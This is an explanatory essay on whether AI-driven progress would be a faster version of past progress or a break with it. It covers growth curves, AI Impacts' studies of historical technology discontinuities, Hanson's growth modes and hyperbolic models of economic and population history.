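# Is AI-driven progress a faster version of past progress or a break with it?

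## What "faster" and "a break" mean when applied to progress

Researchers who compare progress driven by artificial intelligence (AI) with past progress try to estimate how much faster science, technology and the economy will change once AI does a large share of the work. They pick a quantity with a long record, such as economic output or the speed of computers, work out how fast it grew before, and compare that rate with a forecast or a recent measurement. Some critics think the old record already implies the coming acceleration. Others expect AI to change the world so much that the old quantities will no longer mean anything. The argument is decades older than today's AI systems and draws on economic history, the history of technology and the mathematics of growth.

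Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, has repeatedly compared artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across intellectual work, to the Industrial Revolution. He expects it to amount to "10 times the industrial revolution at 10 times the speed", over a decade instead of a century, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) quotes him in nearly the same words. If the Industrial Revolution produced one unit of change in a hundred years, then ten units in ten years would be a hundred times the old rate, rather than ten. This calculation only works if a "unit of change" is something people could count in both periods.

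### Four claims

Someone who says that AI makes progress faster, or breaks with the past, may hold any of four positions:

1. Constant speed-up: the process behind past progress carries on as before, at a higher speed that then stays the same.
2. Continued acceleration: past progress was speeding up all along, and AI is the next stretch of the same curve.
3. Measurable break: AI knocks progress off its old trend, through a jump or a new growth rate, but one scale still fits both sides of the change.
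4. Lost unit: no scale fits both sides, so "ten times faster" has no meaning.

An invented example helps to distinguish "faster" from "a break". Suppose an official counts the papers a research field publishes each month, as a stand-in for how much the field discovers. The count has doubled every 12 months since records began. Let today's count equal 1.

Growth with a constant doubling time (the time a quantity takes to double) is exponential. The formula is

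x(t) = 2^(t/D)

where x is the count as a multiple of today's, t is the number of months from today and D is the doubling time. With D at 12, the count reaches 2 after one year, 4 after two and 32 after five. The yearly gain keeps getting bigger, from 1 in the first year to 16 in the fifth, and for that reason people often call exponential growth "accelerating". In proportion to what is already there, though, the pace never changes. A steady exponential is therefore a case of constant speed.

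In the constant speed-up, the doubling time falls to 6 months and stays there, so the count reaches 4 after one year and 1,024 after five. The acceleration factor is the old doubling time divided by the new one. Here it is 2, so each calendar year brings what used to take two years. "A century of progress in a decade" means a factor of 10, which on this series would require a doubling about every five weeks.

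Continued acceleration needs a different curve. In hyperbolic growth the doubling time shrinks as the quantity rises, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. The simplest formula is

x(t) = T/(T − t)

where T is that date. Put T at 24 months. The count doubles after 12 months, again after 6 more, then after 3, then after 1.5. Each doubling uses up half of the time that remains, so infinitely many of them fit into 24 months, and after the tenth only about 17 hours are left. No field can publish infinitely many papers, of course. Something has to bend the curve before month 24, and nothing in the formula shows how long before.

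The same formula also implies that the count doubled over the 24 months before today and over the 48 months before that. Anyone who claims continued acceleration needs a past record in which doubling times shrank like this. The official's record, with its steady doubling time of 12 months, would rule the claim out. If doubling times then began to shrink from today onwards, the field would have left its old trend.

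In the measurable break, the count jumps 32-fold overnight and then goes back to doubling every 12 months. Such a jump is a discontinuity, which AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical technology records, defines as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have predicted. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years by which the progress came early. A 32-fold jump is five doublings, which would have taken five years at the earlier rate.

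| Months from today | Old trend | Constant speed-up | Continued acceleration | Jump, then old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 32 |
| 12 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 64 |
| 18 | 2.8 | 8 | 4 | 91 |
| 21 | 3.4 | 11 | 8 | 108 |
| 24 | 4 | 16 | no finite value | 128 |
| 60 | 32 | 1,024 | no finite value | 1,024 |

After 12 months the hyperbola and the old trend both stand at 2, so an observer who saw only those values could not tell whether explosive growth was coming. After 60 months the speed-up and the jump both stand at 1,024. Measured from just before the change, each field has made ten years of progress at the old pace in five years, so its average speed was twice the old pace. But the field that sped up is still growing at double speed, while the field that jumped went back to its old pace five years ago.

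### Telling the claims apart

A constant speed-up and a break to a new growth rate can produce exactly the same growth curve, but the underlying processes differ. If the old process simply runs twice as fast, everything tied to it should also run about twice as fast, including papers, the experiments behind them and the medicines that eventually result. If some of these speed up much more than others, something new has taken over part of the work.

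Book production in Western Europe is an example of a new process that can be measured on an old scale. AI Impacts found that its doubling time fell from 104 years to 43 shortly after the invention of the printing press, an acceleration factor of about 2.4. The data points are fifty or a hundred years apart, so the timing is imprecise. Printers had replaced scribes, but printed books were similar enough to handwritten ones for a historian to divide one rate by the other.

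Whether a record contains a jump depends on which curve one extends from the earlier data. AI Impacts compared the tonnage and displacement of the Royal Navy's first-rate line-of-battle ships between 1637 and 1876 with projections from earlier ships. Against a linear or exponential trend, tonnage made eleven jumps equal to between ten and a hundred years of earlier progress, and displacement made six. Against a suitable hyperbola, neither measure made a jump of more than ten years. Being able to find such a hyperbola is weaker than evidence that shipbuilding followed one. Still, "it broke the trend" and "it continued the trend" can both be fair descriptions of the same ships until somebody gives an independent reason to prefer one curve.

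*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), a philosophical analysis, quotes an argument about AI with halving doubling times that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 1996. In the argument, computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work. Once AI systems as able as human researchers do that work, and run on the computers they design, each doubling of speed halves the calendar time of the next round: two years, then one year, then six months, then three months, and so on, adding up to four years. Growth is exponential at first, and doubling times start to shrink only when machines take over the research, so Yudkowsky was describing a measurable break, even though the curve after the break is hyperbolic.

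Robin Hanson, an economist, objected in a mailing-list exchange with Yudkowsky that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings take longer over each step. Yudkowsky answered that speed alone would be enough, without any gain in intelligence. If the workers in the toy series become twice as fast with every doubling, and each doubling takes the same amount of work as the last, the doubling times are 12, 6 and 3 months. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, the doubling times stay at 12 months and growth is only exponential. If it takes four times as much, they are 12, 24 and 48 months, and progress slows down. Doubling times shorten only if the work per doubling grows by a smaller factor than the workers' speed, and whether it does is an empirical question about research.

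In a 1998 message, Yudkowsky wrote that he had meant the scenario as an introduction to positive feedback, and conceded that nothing justified continuing the eighteen-month doubling time endlessly. Three years later, a reader calculated that if the doubling time was 18 months in March 2001 and kept halving, the curve would go vertical in March 2004 (18 + 9 + 4.5 and so on comes to 36 months). Yudkowsky replied that the series was "a metaphor, not a projection" and could not begin before human-equivalent AI researchers existed.

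### The common unit

Comparing a new rate of progress with an old one requires a common unit, one that means the same thing before and after the change. A jump does not remove that unit just by being large. AI Impacts estimates that the arrival of nuclear weapons equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate in energy released per weight of explosive. That break was enormous, but we can still measure it because a joule from uranium is the same as a joule from TNT. Anyone who states the size of a jump in years has already assumed a common unit.

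As an example of a lost unit, suppose that AI systems begin to write the field's papers. The number of papers may keep doubling, jump, or grow hyperbolically, but it no longer tracks how much the field finds out. It could be far too high if most of the new papers repeat one another, or too low if a single AI-written paper settles what used to take fifty. Even with correct arithmetic, an acceleration factor calculated from this count would not measure how much progress had sped up.

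Even so, the failure of one measure does not show that no common unit remains. The official could instead count confirmed results, or time how long the field takes to solve a standard problem. Anyone who claims that no common unit remains has to argue that every possible replacement would fail too.

A common unit also requires more than a ranking. Chalmers defines superintelligence as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, and he acknowledges that this makes sense only if intelligence is a property that can be compared between systems. He therefore assumes, for the sake of argument, a measure that gives every system a value. But the apparent speed of progress depends on which scale is used. Inverting the hyperbolic count gives months per paper instead of papers per month. This falls from 1 to a half by month 12, a quarter by month 18 and an eighth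 by month 21, along a straight line that reaches zero at month 24. Measured in papers per month, the field's output grows without limit as month 24 approaches, while measured in months per paper, the field improves at a steady pace. Both scales put the months in the same order, so a ranking cannot settle which of them shows the real speed.

### Where the question came from

The earliest well-known statement of the problem is in the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and a pioneer of computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. Ulam's sentence contains two of the four claims. Ever accelerating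 progress is continued acceleration, while the end of human affairs as people know them is closer to the lost unit.

The mathematical term, if Ulam meant it strictly, supports the same reading. A hyperbola goes to infinity at its final date, whereas a function near an essential singularity approaches no value, not even infinity. Just before this passage, Ulam reports another of von Neumann's worries, that people might lose interest in abstract science and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". This worry has received far less attention, but it bears more directly on units, since a measure of scientific progress is of little use to people who no longer care about science. Ulam also describes how von Neumann forecast politics by extending the patterns of history. Most of his guesses about the Second World War were right, but the calamity he thought extremely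 likely soon afterwards did not happen.

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, pointed out that von Neumann was apparently not thinking of machines cleverer than people. That idea came from the statistician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though most writers date it to 1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

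Good's argument gives a reason to expect a break but does not specify a growth curve. Each machine might improve on the last by a smaller amount, or take longer to do so, which is Hanson's objection again. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century and that it would transform society in "an unimaginable way" (quoted on organism.earth). No one had built one by the end of the century, so his date was wrong, but that neither confirms nor refutes the mechanism he proposed.

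Later writers put all of this under the word "singularity". Chalmers cites a division of them into three schools: accelerating change, which he associates with the futurist Ray Kurzweil; the event horizon, associated with Vinge; and the intelligence explosion, associated with Good. An event horizon in this sense is a limit to prediction, which is easy to confuse with a limit to measurement. Nobody in 1700 could have predicted the economy of 1900, yet historians routinely compare the economies of those years. The word remains in use. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, introduced the text of his October 2026 lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting with the view that the early stages of the singularity are evident (Clark 2026, *Import AI 477*). To test that view, a listener first has to find out which of the four claims he is making.

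### The order of the tests

Anyone judging a claim that progress has accelerated should first ask what quantity the speaker means and whether it still tracks what people chose it to measure, because every later figure depends on the answer. If it doesn't, and no substitute tracks that better, there is no acceleration factor to argue about.

The next step is to choose whether a straight line, an exponential or a hyperbola best fits the record from before the change. The judge has to make this choice before looking for a break, as the example of the Royal Navy's ships shows. The judge can then state how far progress departed from the chosen curve, giving a jump in years of earlier progress and a change of rate as an acceleration factor. Telling the two apart requires data from enough intermediate dates.

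That should come before asking how widely the result applies. A field may write its papers ten times as fast and still wait as long as ever for its experiments. A step that does not speed up and so holds back the whole process is a bottleneck, and a speedup measured in one activity is weak evidence about the rest until someone has looked for bottlenecks. Forecasts need one more test because forecasters have no measurements from after the change. They rely on a reference class, the set of past cases on which they base the forecast, and anyone judging the forecast has to decide whether steam engines, computers or printing presses are enough like AI to belong in it.

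## Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress

Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts searched the history of technology for jumps to judge how likely one is in AI. If jumps are rare in other technologies, anyone who predicts one in AI needs a special reason. The search required a rule for identifying jumps and measuring their size.

### The procedure

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the rule, which comes down to five steps:

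1. Choose a metric. For Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, which removed the seeds from cotton, this might be the pounds that one worker could clean in a day, or the cost of producing a dollar's worth of clean cotton.
2. Assemble the record, taking the best value that the sources confirm for each date.
3. Choose the shape of the earlier trend. The researchers used a straight line or an exponential unless the data very clearly followed something else, and in doubtful cases they leaned towards the exponential.
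4. Divide the new advance by the earlier yearly rate, which gives the years that the old trend would have needed. Then subtract the years that actually passed since the previous data point.
5. Check whether the jump survives other reasonable readings of the record. If the earlier points are few or scattered, it is no surprise when a new one lands far from the chosen line. AI Impacts calls a jump "robust" only when a researcher judges that it clearly left an established trend.

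A jump worth 10 to 100 years is "moderate", and anything above that is "large".

In the project's own example, a record stands at 600 units after rising by 2 units a year. Five years later an invention takes it to 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of earlier progress, and 5 years have gone by, so the jump is 95 years. For an exponential trend the calculation uses ratios instead of differences:

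jump = ln(new value / last value) / g − years since the last value

where ln is the natural logarithm and g is the earlier yearly growth rate. Suppose the record had taken 50 years to climb from 500 to 600, which is the same 2 units a year. Then g is ln(600/500)/50, or about 0.36 percent, and the jump shrinks to 74 years, although the invention is exactly the same.

Because of the subtraction in step 4, the straight-line method would show no jump if the 800 had arrived a hundred years after the 600. The sudden gain after a long pause would only bring the record back to its old line.

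### Ten large jumps

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that after examining 37 trends (38 by another count in the same post), researchers had found 63 events that put some metric at least ten years ahead of its trend. Ten were large and robust, five were moderate and robust, and the other 48 were less clear. The table lists the ten large ones, with the sizes that AI Impacts calculated.

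| Event | Year | Metric | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | more than 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a 140-character message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
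| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of a military payload (also of passengers) | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | more than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload | about 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic | 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

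The five moderate events were the warship HMS *Warrior* (1860), the Eiffel Tower (1889), the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft (1956), some pellets shot into space (1957) and the Burj Khalifa skyscraper (2009). Many of the unclear events have very large calculated jumps. Two obscure cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each show a jump of over a thousand years, but possibly only because nobody has found records of earlier gins. Whitney's famous gin shows a jump of 10 to 25 years.

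Even some entries in the table depend on which curve is fitted to earlier progress. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it 400 years ahead if the trend was exponential, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if the largest ships were following the hyperbola that fits the Royal Navy's ships. That hyperbola went to infinity about 11 to 13 years after the *Great Eastern*, so even a much larger ship could hardly have been further ahead.

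Steady progress can also show up in a metric as a sudden jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but none could count towards the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until it could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The Wright brothers' first aircraft had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly what the fastest liner averaged in 1909, so with enough range it would have been at most about six years ahead of the trend for ships. The first plane with enough range crossed in 1919 at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Ballistic missiles are similar, because a missile that flies unpowered for most of its route has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all. Grace points out that someone who had followed the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump of 1957.

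Jumps often coincided with a change in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that somebody should check. The superconductors fit the pattern. Their record temperature rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before YBa2Cu3O7 and by 5.7 kelvin a year after it, about 14 times as fast, in addition to the jump itself. But a rate can also change without an obvious break. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* reports that the longest span grew by 0.25 feet a year before 1826 and by 35 feet a year afterwards, with no clear turning point between the two rates.

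### Nuclear weapons by weight and by cost

The usual measure of an explosive is its relative effectiveness, the weight of TNT needed to match the explosion from one unit of the explosive's weight. Chemical explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from roughly 0.5 to 2. "Fat Man", the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, reached about 4,500.

Going from 0.5 to 2 in a thousand years means one doubling every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about 11 doublings, so these rounded figures give a jump of about 5,600 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data to reach the figure in the table. A straight line through the rounded figures would give three million years. All these fits put the jump far beyond a century, so the verdict holds, but the exact number means very little.

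The jump is also large in years partly because earlier progress was so slow. If explosive strength doubled once every 500 years, a sudden increase of just 1.4 percent would count as ten years of progress.

The jump disappears when measured by explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that, in 2014 prices, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920, and enough ammonium nitrate to release the same energy cost about $5,600. One additional 20-kiloton bomb in 1946 cost around $335 million, or $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent. Dividing the full $20 billion cost of the Manhattan Project among the nine bombs the United States had built by then gives $111,000 per ton.

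This evidence is thin. The price of a bomb comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked Fat Man's pilot just before take-off whether he knew what it had cost. The nuclear figures cover entire bombs, and the conventional ones only the explosive inside. AI Impacts also had no long record of prices, so it could not calculate a jump in years. Nuclear explosives eventually became cheap. An American plan from 2013 for 3,000 weapons works out at very roughly $400 per ton. But someone tracking only cost would have had no reason to single out 1945. An air force that has to carry the bomb would care much more about weight than cost.

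A critic in an online discussion of AI Impacts' work objected that both trend lines miss the fact that mattered, which is that nuclear fuel holds about a million times as much energy per weight as chemical explosives. The laws of physics set that ratio, and the critic thought the ratio determined the strategic situation after the war. Nobody could have found the ratio by extending a line from gunpowder to TNT, but measurements of atomic masses in the early twentieth century would have suggested it.

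Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, had also traced the jump to physics. In the table of energy sources she used, tritium, the weakest nuclear source, stores about 4,000 times as much energy per kilogram as hydrogen, the strongest chemical one, with nothing in between. She added that a nuclear chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, so inventors could not have started with weak bombs and improved them. A reader disputed this, since badly made nuclear bombs can "fizzle" and the United States later built one with a yield of only 10 tons of TNT. The reply was that even that weapon's yield per unit of weight was much closer to that of other nuclear bombs than to that of conventional ones.

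The critic is right that physics would have been a better guide for a forecaster in 1939 than the record of explosives. But physics does not determine how big the first step will be. In Grace's table, uranium holds about 17 million times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, while Fat Man achieved 4,500 times as much. A researcher at AI Impacts compared the bomb with the laser, whose physical advantage over other light sources was at least as great. The first laser was still not very useful, because its inventors could start with a poor one and improve it. Uranium and plutonium were so scarce and expensive that the bomb's builders had every reason to make the first one work as a weapon.

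### Penicillin and deaths from syphilis

Penicillin was an obvious candidate for a jump, and AI Impacts looked for one in the history of syphilis. According to Grace (2015), *Penicillin and syphilis*, American deaths from the disease fell by 98 percent in the middle of the twentieth century, but gradually. AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) covers the years from 1916 to 2015, and the largest departure from the trend was equal to only five years of earlier progress. It came around 1940, but American manufacturers did not have enough penicillin for even ten patients until June 1942. The Surgeon General had begun a national campaign against syphilis in 1938, which might explain some of the early decline. AI Impacts calls the timing strange and says its researchers may have misunderstood something.

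Reported cases fell by about 80 percent over fifteen years. The biggest change, in 1944, equaled four years of earlier progress, but the data begin in 1941, so there is hardly any earlier trend to compare it with.

Among patients who finished treatment, cure rates show no jump either. The older treatment with arsenic and bismuth cured more than 90 percent of them, and penicillin at first cured about 85 percent. But the older treatment took about a year and could be dangerous, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received a full dose. Penicillin took about eight days, and nearly everyone could complete it. If both sets of figures define a cure the same way, the older drugs would have cured about 22 of every 100 patients who began treatment, and penicillin about 85.

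On this measure, penicillin may well have been a jump. Grace thought in 2015 that it could represent at least thirty years of earlier progress, provided that little had improved since salvarsan, an arsenic drug from 1910. The later study suggests it probably wasn't a jump, because salvarsan had been an enormous improvement on mercury, which killed many patients. Without figures for the decades before penicillin, both estimates are guesses. Penicillin was clearly a huge advance even if it wasn't a jump, so we can't reliably tell from an invention's importance whether it produced one.

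Another critic doubts that such graphs capture what people mean by a break. He argues that European shipbuilders could watch their ships grow over generations, but progress in large ships would not have looked continuous to the Aztecs. This is a fair complaint about the choice of metric, since a record of the largest ship to reach Mexico would contain a jump, and for some purposes that record is the right one to use.

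### How suspected jumps entered the list

AI Impacts collected around ninety suggestions from questions on Facebook and Quora, private conversations, image searches for graphs with abrupt changes, and a public appeal. Discover reported that the appeal offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples. The researchers then looked for data, giving priority to metrics that seemed likely to contain a jump.

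Of the trends they examined, 32 percent contained at least one large, robust jump. The rate for technology in general could be very different. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 technologies really jumped. The public remembers and submits 15 of these, along with 25 others that only seemed dramatic. Researchers who check all 40 without error will find jumps in 15, or 37.5 percent, although the true rate is 2 percent. They cannot recover the true rate unless they know how much more readily people submit real jumps than false ones.

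AI Impacts acknowledges this and offers its figure as a loose upper bound. Incomplete records bias the figure the other way, because jumps in periods without data go unnoticed. The figure also depends on the mix of metrics. Features of individual products, such as ship size or building height, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, while all other metrics averaged 0.7. A single determined sponsor can build an oversized ship even if nobody needs it. The *Great Eastern*, for example, never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The list is therefore good evidence that large jumps happen and of how they come about, but poor evidence of their frequency.

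Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had followed up one of the project's research ideas in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, later tried to get a fairer rate. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps when they compiled it. He read briefly about each and used his own judgement instead of fitting curves. He concluded that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none.

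Sempere called 12 of the discontinuities "big", which is 24 percent of his sample of 50. He assumed that about a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving 4, or 8 percent of the sample, which he rounded to 10 percent. That assumption has some support from the overlap between the two projects, because AI Impacts had investigated eight of the technologies on his list, nearly all of which he considered big jumps, and had found jumps in three.

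To turn this into a yearly rate, he measured how long the technologies took to reach their first big jump, leaving out printing because of its very long history. He counted from 1750 or from the technology's beginning, whichever was later. The average was 88 years, which works out to roughly a 1 percent chance per year for a technology that jumps at some point. Given a 10 percent chance that a technology jumps at all, the overall chance is about 0.1 percent per year.

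His sample avoids the worst of the selection problem, but it relies on one person's quick reading, and he admitted that his interest in discontinuities might lead him to see too many. An AI Impacts researcher also pointed out that some entries on the list are as broad as robotics, and a field that contains hundreds of technologies is likely to include a jump somewhere even if each technology rarely has one. The 10 percent figure could therefore be too high or too low for AI, depending on whether AI counts as one technology or a whole field.

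### The 2018 judgement on AI

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) predates most of these results. The newest system it discusses is AlphaZero, a program that taught itself several board games. AI Impacts judged the base rate of large jumps to be extremely low and said it knew of no compelling argument for expecting AI to be an exception. It called the question open and acknowledged that many thinkers disagreed.

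AI Impacts responds to the main arguments for a jump. The first is that there could be an intelligence explosion. AI Impacts replies that feedback loops are common and very rarely run fast enough and far enough to dominate everything else. The second is that once one human-level system exists, its owners could run a huge number of copies. AI Impacts answers that each copy would only replace slightly worse software, unless the first system was already a leap. The third is that intelligence may depend on one simple discovery. AI Impacts replies that people have discovered many simple things and jumps are still rare.

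AI Impacts also uses an invented example to dispute some people's expectation that smooth technical progress will produce a sudden leap in value when it crosses a threshold. In the example, guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets pass 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed, and buyers would face a much better gun at a much higher price. Bullet speed would jump while value for money barely changed. The cost figures for nuclear weapons fit this reasoning, though they are too weak to prove it.

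Several of these replies rely on the low base rate of large jumps, but the project later found more of them. It had verified about five jumps of more than ten years in 2018 and had fifteen robust ones by 2020. Grace wrote that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. The project had also checked two AI records, chess ratings and image recognition errors, and found no jump of ten years in either. Sempere raised his estimate of the chance of a large jump in AI from 10 to 30 percent, at about 2 percent per year if AI jumps at all, and said he had not done this in a principled way.

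The reply about feedback loops concerns an intelligence explosion, which AI Impacts concedes would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the one before. A low rate of past jumps is therefore weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, and the argument has to be about how strong the feedback would be.

The ten-year threshold also suits slow technologies better than fast ones. If a quantity doubles every four months, a jump has to multiply it about a billionfold to equal ten years of progress. In a discussion of Sempere's estimate, one participant considered a secret government project that spent ten thousand times as much on AI as the largest projects of the day. He calculated that this spending would have put the project slightly less than four years ahead of the trend, given how fast AI training was then growing.

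## Fitting a growth curve to economic history

To decide whether the world economy has broken its trend, an analyst first has to choose a curve for the earlier record, as AI Impacts did for ships and explosives. People have defended three curves: a steady exponential since industrialisation, a series of exponentials, each faster than the last, and a single hyperbola through all of history. Each fits at least part of the data, but they set very different standards for what counts as a break.

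The usual measure is gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, though it may not track welfare or capability. David Roodman, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy), assembled a widely cited series of GWP estimates in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). The series starts in 10,000 BC with 4 million people who each live on $400 a year, or $1.6 billion in total at 1990 prices. By 2019 GWP had reached about $74 trillion. Most people lived barely above subsistence until about 1800, so until then output grew mostly because the population did.

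### Steady growth since industrialisation

American output per person has grown by an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820, according to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020). At that rate it doubled about every 41 years, through two world wars, the Depression and the arrival of electricity and computers. *Exponential growth is the baseline*, an essay on technological stagnation from The Roots of Progress, argues that people should expect at least exponential growth, based on records like this. A conventional forecast for this century is that world growth will settle at 2.5 percent a year or less as population levels off and poorer countries finish catching up.

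The steady growth is in output per person. American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s. If output per person grew at its average rate in both decades, total output growth fell from about 4.6 percent a year to 2.4 percent.

Economists also lack a simple explanation for the steadiness. In the standard growth model, which Robert Solow helped develop in the 1950s, output per person grows at a constant rate because the model assumes that technology improves at a constant rate. This assumption excludes the possibility that richer societies speed up technology by spending more on research. The economist Charles Jones suggested that steady population growth was the underlying cause, since more people means more researchers. But American population growth fell by three quarters without an obvious effect on output per person. Two centuries of steady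 growth are good evidence about the near future, but they don't show that growth must stay steady.

If this curve is right, a large acceleration from AI would be a break. Some economists use "explosive growth" for anything above 30 percent a year. Going from 2.5 to 30 percent would cut the doubling time from 28 years to less than three, an acceleration factor of more than ten. The world as a whole has had no acceleration close to that size in the industrial record.

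### Hanson's growth modes

The industrial record is short, and growth before it was far slower. Robin Hanson, the economist who objected to Yudkowsky's halving series, treated history as a sequence of "growth modes", each with its own constant doubling time. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits three modes to 54 estimates of world product since 2 million BC. The table gives the results from the May 2000 revision of the paper, which Hanson last revised in December 2000.

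| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Speed relative to the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times |

The table lists a predecessor for foraging because Hanson compared it with the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years. To forecast the next mode, he assumed that it would speed up growth by the same factor as one of the earlier transitions. Dividing 6.3 years by each of the three factors gives doubling times between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. In the final version, Hanson (2000) wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century, with a doubling time measured in days.

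An economy that doubles every 6.3 years grows by about 11 percent a year, and the world economy has never done that. Hanson explained the difference by the way he joined the modes together:

output = (x^c + y^c)^(1/c)

where x is the older mode, y is the newer one and c sets how abruptly one replaces the other. At c = 1 the modes simply add up. For the change from foraging to farming the best fit was 2.4, which makes it sharp, perhaps because farmers and foragers competed for the same land. For the change to industry it was 0.094, which makes it so gradual that the world would be only halfway through it in 2020.

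Halfway through a transition, the formula puts growth at the average of the two modes' rates, or about 5.5 percent a year. But GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of about 3.7 percent a year. The industrial mode may therefore be slower than Hanson estimated, and every forecast of the next mode starts from his estimate.

He also tried a plain sum of four exponentials, which fits almost as well. Its doubling times are 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, and the same reasoning puts the next doubling time between about two and a half weeks and four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends*, an earlier message (Hanson 1998), had given a range of one month to four years. With so few transitions, a small change in how the model combines the growth modes can change the forecast a hundredfold.

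The timing is even less certain. If the industrial era lasted for as many doublings as foraging or farming had, Hanson's preferred fit put the next transition in 1976 or 1996. He knew when he wrote this that no transition had happened by either date. Using the growth of brains as the guide instead moved the date to 2072.

Hanson explains the modes by arguing that some kinds of growth become possible only once the economy has reached a certain size or density, or has a certain technology. On his account, AI would be a break from one constant growth rate to another, with both rates measurable in world product. But the breaks follow a pattern. If every mode brought eight doublings and ran 150 times as fast as the one before, a mode with a two-week doubling time would last 16 weeks, and the next would last about 18 hours. Over a long enough period, such a series of faster and faster exponentials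 looks much like a hyperbola, and Roodman points out that it would also reach infinity at a finite date.

### Deriving the hyperbola

A hyperbola needs only one rule for the whole of history, which is that a larger economy grows faster. Let Y be output and suppose that

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

where a and b are constants. The growth rate is dY/dt divided by Y, or aY^b. If b is zero, the growth rate never changes and Y grows exponentially. If b is positive, the growth rate rises with Y. Separating the variables gives

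Y^(−1−b) dY = a dt

and integrating from today, when output is Y₀, gives

Y^(−b) = Y₀^(−b) − abt

Y = (Y₀^(−b) − abt)^(−1/b)

The expression in brackets shrinks steadily and reaches zero when t = Y₀^(−b)/(ab). At that moment Y is infinite. Because today's growth rate g is aY₀^b, the time left simplifies to

time to infinity = 1/(b × g)

An economy currently growing by 3 percent a year therefore reaches infinite output in 33 years if b = 1, and in 67 years if b = 0.5. Any positive b, however small, leads to infinite output at some date.

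In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave a reason to expect b to be positive. Before modern times, better technology mostly made populations larger instead of richer, because a population grew until its members were back near subsistence. A better plough let the same land feed a larger village. A larger population in turn produces more technology, because each person has some chance of having a useful idea, which everybody can then use. Twice as many people therefore produce twice as many ideas, and each idea helps twice as many people.

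In symbols, let P be population and A the level of technology. If ideas come in proportion to the number of people, the growth rate of A is proportional to P. If population keeps up with what technology can feed, the growth rate of P is proportional to the growth rate of A. Putting the two together gives

dP/dt = aP²

which is the earlier equation with b = 1. If a world of 10 million people grows by 0.01 percent a year, a world of 100 million grows by 0.1 percent and a world of a billion by 1 percent. Kremer tested this on population estimates that go back a million years, and his estimates of b, as Roodman reports them, include 1.03 and 1.22.

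### The doomsday equation of 1960

Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born cyberneticist, and two colleagues at the University of Illinois had already fitted such a curve in the journal *Science* in 1960. They used 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and arrived at

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The bottom of the fraction reaches zero late in 2026, and the paper named Friday, 13 November as the day. Von Foerster did not expect this literally, according to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, and used the equation to draw attention to population growth.

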